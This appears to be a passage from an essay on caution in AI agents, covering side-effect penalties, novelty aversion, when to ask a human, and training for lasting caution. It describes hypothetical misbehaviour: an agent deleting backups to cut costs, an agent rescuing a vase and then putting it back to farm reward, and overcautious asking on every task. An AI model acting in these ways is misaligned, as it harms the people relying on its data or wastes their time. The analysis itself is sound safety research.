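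Turner and colleagues' agent avoided harmful side effects in small grid worlds, even when the researchers chose the other goals at random. This is encouraging because designers may not have to list everything worth preserving. But the method has no guarantee like the quantilizer's. The penalty counts both gains and losses in ability, so it discourages the agent from gathering power but also from picking up a useful tool.

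How well a penalty for side effects works depends on what the agent's action is compared with. *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a vase on a conveyor belt that will fall off unless the agent rescues it. If the penalty compares the world with its starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that have nothing to do with it. If the penalty compares the world with what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent has an incentive to collect its reward for rescuing the vase and then put it back on the belt. Comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on removes this incentive, but it also gives the agent less reason to clean up after itself, because its earlier mess has become part of the baseline. Doing nothing can also be one of the worst choices available, for example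 when the agent is driving a car at high speed.

### The case for caution

The strongest reason for AI agents to favour familiar actions is that common practice contains information about what people want that their instructions leave out. Suppose a company tells an agent to cut its computing bill, and the agent finds that deleting the backups would save the most. People who have done this job rarely delete backups, which is evidence that the company wants to keep them, even though nobody wrote that into the instructions. This reason has little to do with noise. The agent's estimate of the saving could be exactly right, and shrinkage would then have nothing to correct, because the error is in the goal.

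A flawed goal becomes more dangerous as an agent considers more plans. Three plans will probably all be sensible, but a million may include one that exploits the flaw. Competition among many unfamiliar options also made a fixed penalty useful in the earlier calculations, even when the goal was right.

The main argument for exploring, that an agent can drop a bad option after one try, doesn't hold when that try could cause irreversible harm. Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes. Anthropic points out that so many people send Claude similar messages that its decisions are "more like policies than individual choices". An error that one person might make once can happen in thousands of places at once, much as a bad year affects a whole family line of animals in the same habitat.

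But shared behaviour also makes exploration more valuable. If a developer collects the results, one careful trial can inform every copy, so the benefit extends to far more choices than any person will ever make. When an agent has many copies, it therefore makes more sense to try new actions on a small scale first than to avoid them entirely.

### What caution would cost

An agent that avoids unfamiliar actions gives up any benefit they would have had, often without becoming safer, because many of them can be checked before anyone relies on them. For example, an agent can run an unfamiliar program on a test machine, or use a proof checker to verify an argument that no mathematician would have thought of. After a successful check, the estimate of the action's value has little noise left, so penalizing novelty would only discourage good work.

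Familiar actions can also be bad. A language model is mostly familiar with what was common in its training text, which may include an outdated medical treatment or a programming function with a known security hole. Common practices have survived some selection, but like the typewriter keyboard layout, they may have survived because switching was hard. An AI agent that prefers familiar actions would keep following such a practice even if it could easily switch.

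Treating inaction as the safe default has a similar problem. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model that advises letting an operation go ahead if it is already scheduled, but advises against scheduling the same operation if it isn't. The patient's condition is the same in both cases, so at least one piece of advice is wrong. A side-effect penalty measured against inaction could build this mistake into an agent, because it penalizes harm the agent causes but not harm it fails to prevent.

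An action can be familiar to a model but not to the person it affects. A command that wipes a disk may be familiar to a model because it appears in many programming guides, but the result is unprecedented for someone whose only copy of a thesis is on that disk. A new way of sorting a spreadsheet, meanwhile, may be unlike anything in the training text and yet harmless. A penalty on actions unfamiliar to the model would discourage the harmless sort but not the disk wipe. Human-like actions aren't always safe for an AI agent either. Sending an email is harmless when one person does it, but a million copies of an agent doing it at once could bring down a mail server.

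These objections apply much more to caution about novelty itself than to caution about actions that are hard to check or undo. Unfamiliarity is still a sign that the agent may have misjudged an action, but the agent should test the action or ask someone, where it can, before giving up on it.

### Whether good estimates would be enough

An agent whose estimates were already correct for noise and selection wouldn't need a separate liking for familiar actions. It could simply take the action with the highest expected value. Suppose an action gains 1 point if it goes well and loses 100 if it goes badly, while asking a person first costs 0.1 points and always prevents the loss. If the chance of harm is $p$, the agent should ask when

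$$100p>0.1,$$

which means when $p$ is above 0.1%. An agent that knows $p$ will ask at the right times without any added caution. An extra rule to ask every time would cost 0.1 points on each harmless task, which is the kind of behaviour Anthropic complains about.

The agent has to estimate very small probabilities accurately, which is difficult. If it believes that $p$ is 0.05% and the truth is 1%, it will act without asking and lose an average of 1 point each time to save 0.1 points. Developers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 0.1%, and a new kind of action has no past trials. A simple rule, such as asking before deleting data that has no backup, is much easier to test.

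Good estimates also don't help if they are estimates of the wrong thing. The agent that deleted the backups predicted the saving correctly. To avoid deleting them, it would have needed calibrated uncertainty about what the company wanted, as well as about what its actions would do. An agent with that uncertainty would have a reason to ask before doing something its instructions didn't cover, and would behave much like one disposed to be cautious.

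*LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that whether to keep a human bias in a language model should depend on how well the bias performs in the world. By that standard, a crude rule such as preferring familiar actions is justified where estimates are unreliable and mistakes are permanent, and developers should relax it as the evidence improves.

### Whether training can make caution last

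Current models' attitudes to risk and ambiguity are easy to change. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3 to act afraid, it almost never gambled, even at good odds, and when they told it to act angry, it took some gambles that lost money on average. Telling it to be sad slightly increased its ambiguity aversion, but changing its internal activity in a direction associated with sadness reduced that aversion. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026) found that models playing the part of human participants also reproduce status quo bias. A disposition offers little protection if it changes with the role a model is given. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) tested six models on three tasks and found some more consistent than others, but a model that is consistent about risk may not be consistent about unfamiliar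 actions.

Research at Anthropic suggests that the kind of training a developer uses matters. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour in a test built from fictional dilemmas then fell almost to zero, although the training looked quite different from the test. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also helped. Training on cases that resembled the test raised scores on it but didn't improve the results of separate audits.

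If caution works the same way, training an agent on thousands of examples of declining to delete files might teach it only about deleting files. Teaching it why some mistakes matter more than others might generalize further. Anthropic says it explains its rules to Claude for this reason, and that it wants Claude to "exercise good judgment across a wide range of novel situations". But Kutasov and colleagues measured misbehaviour, and a model that behaves ethically can still badly misjudge whether an unfamiliar command is safe.

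A useful test would separate familiarity from danger. It would include common commands that do permanent damage in a particular setting and unusual commands that the agent can easily undo, repeated across different jobs and roles. An agent with the right kind of caution would run the unusual commands but stop before the damaging ones. Until agents reliably pass tests like this, developers can get some of the same protection from backups and restricted permissions, which limit the damage whatever the agent tries to do.
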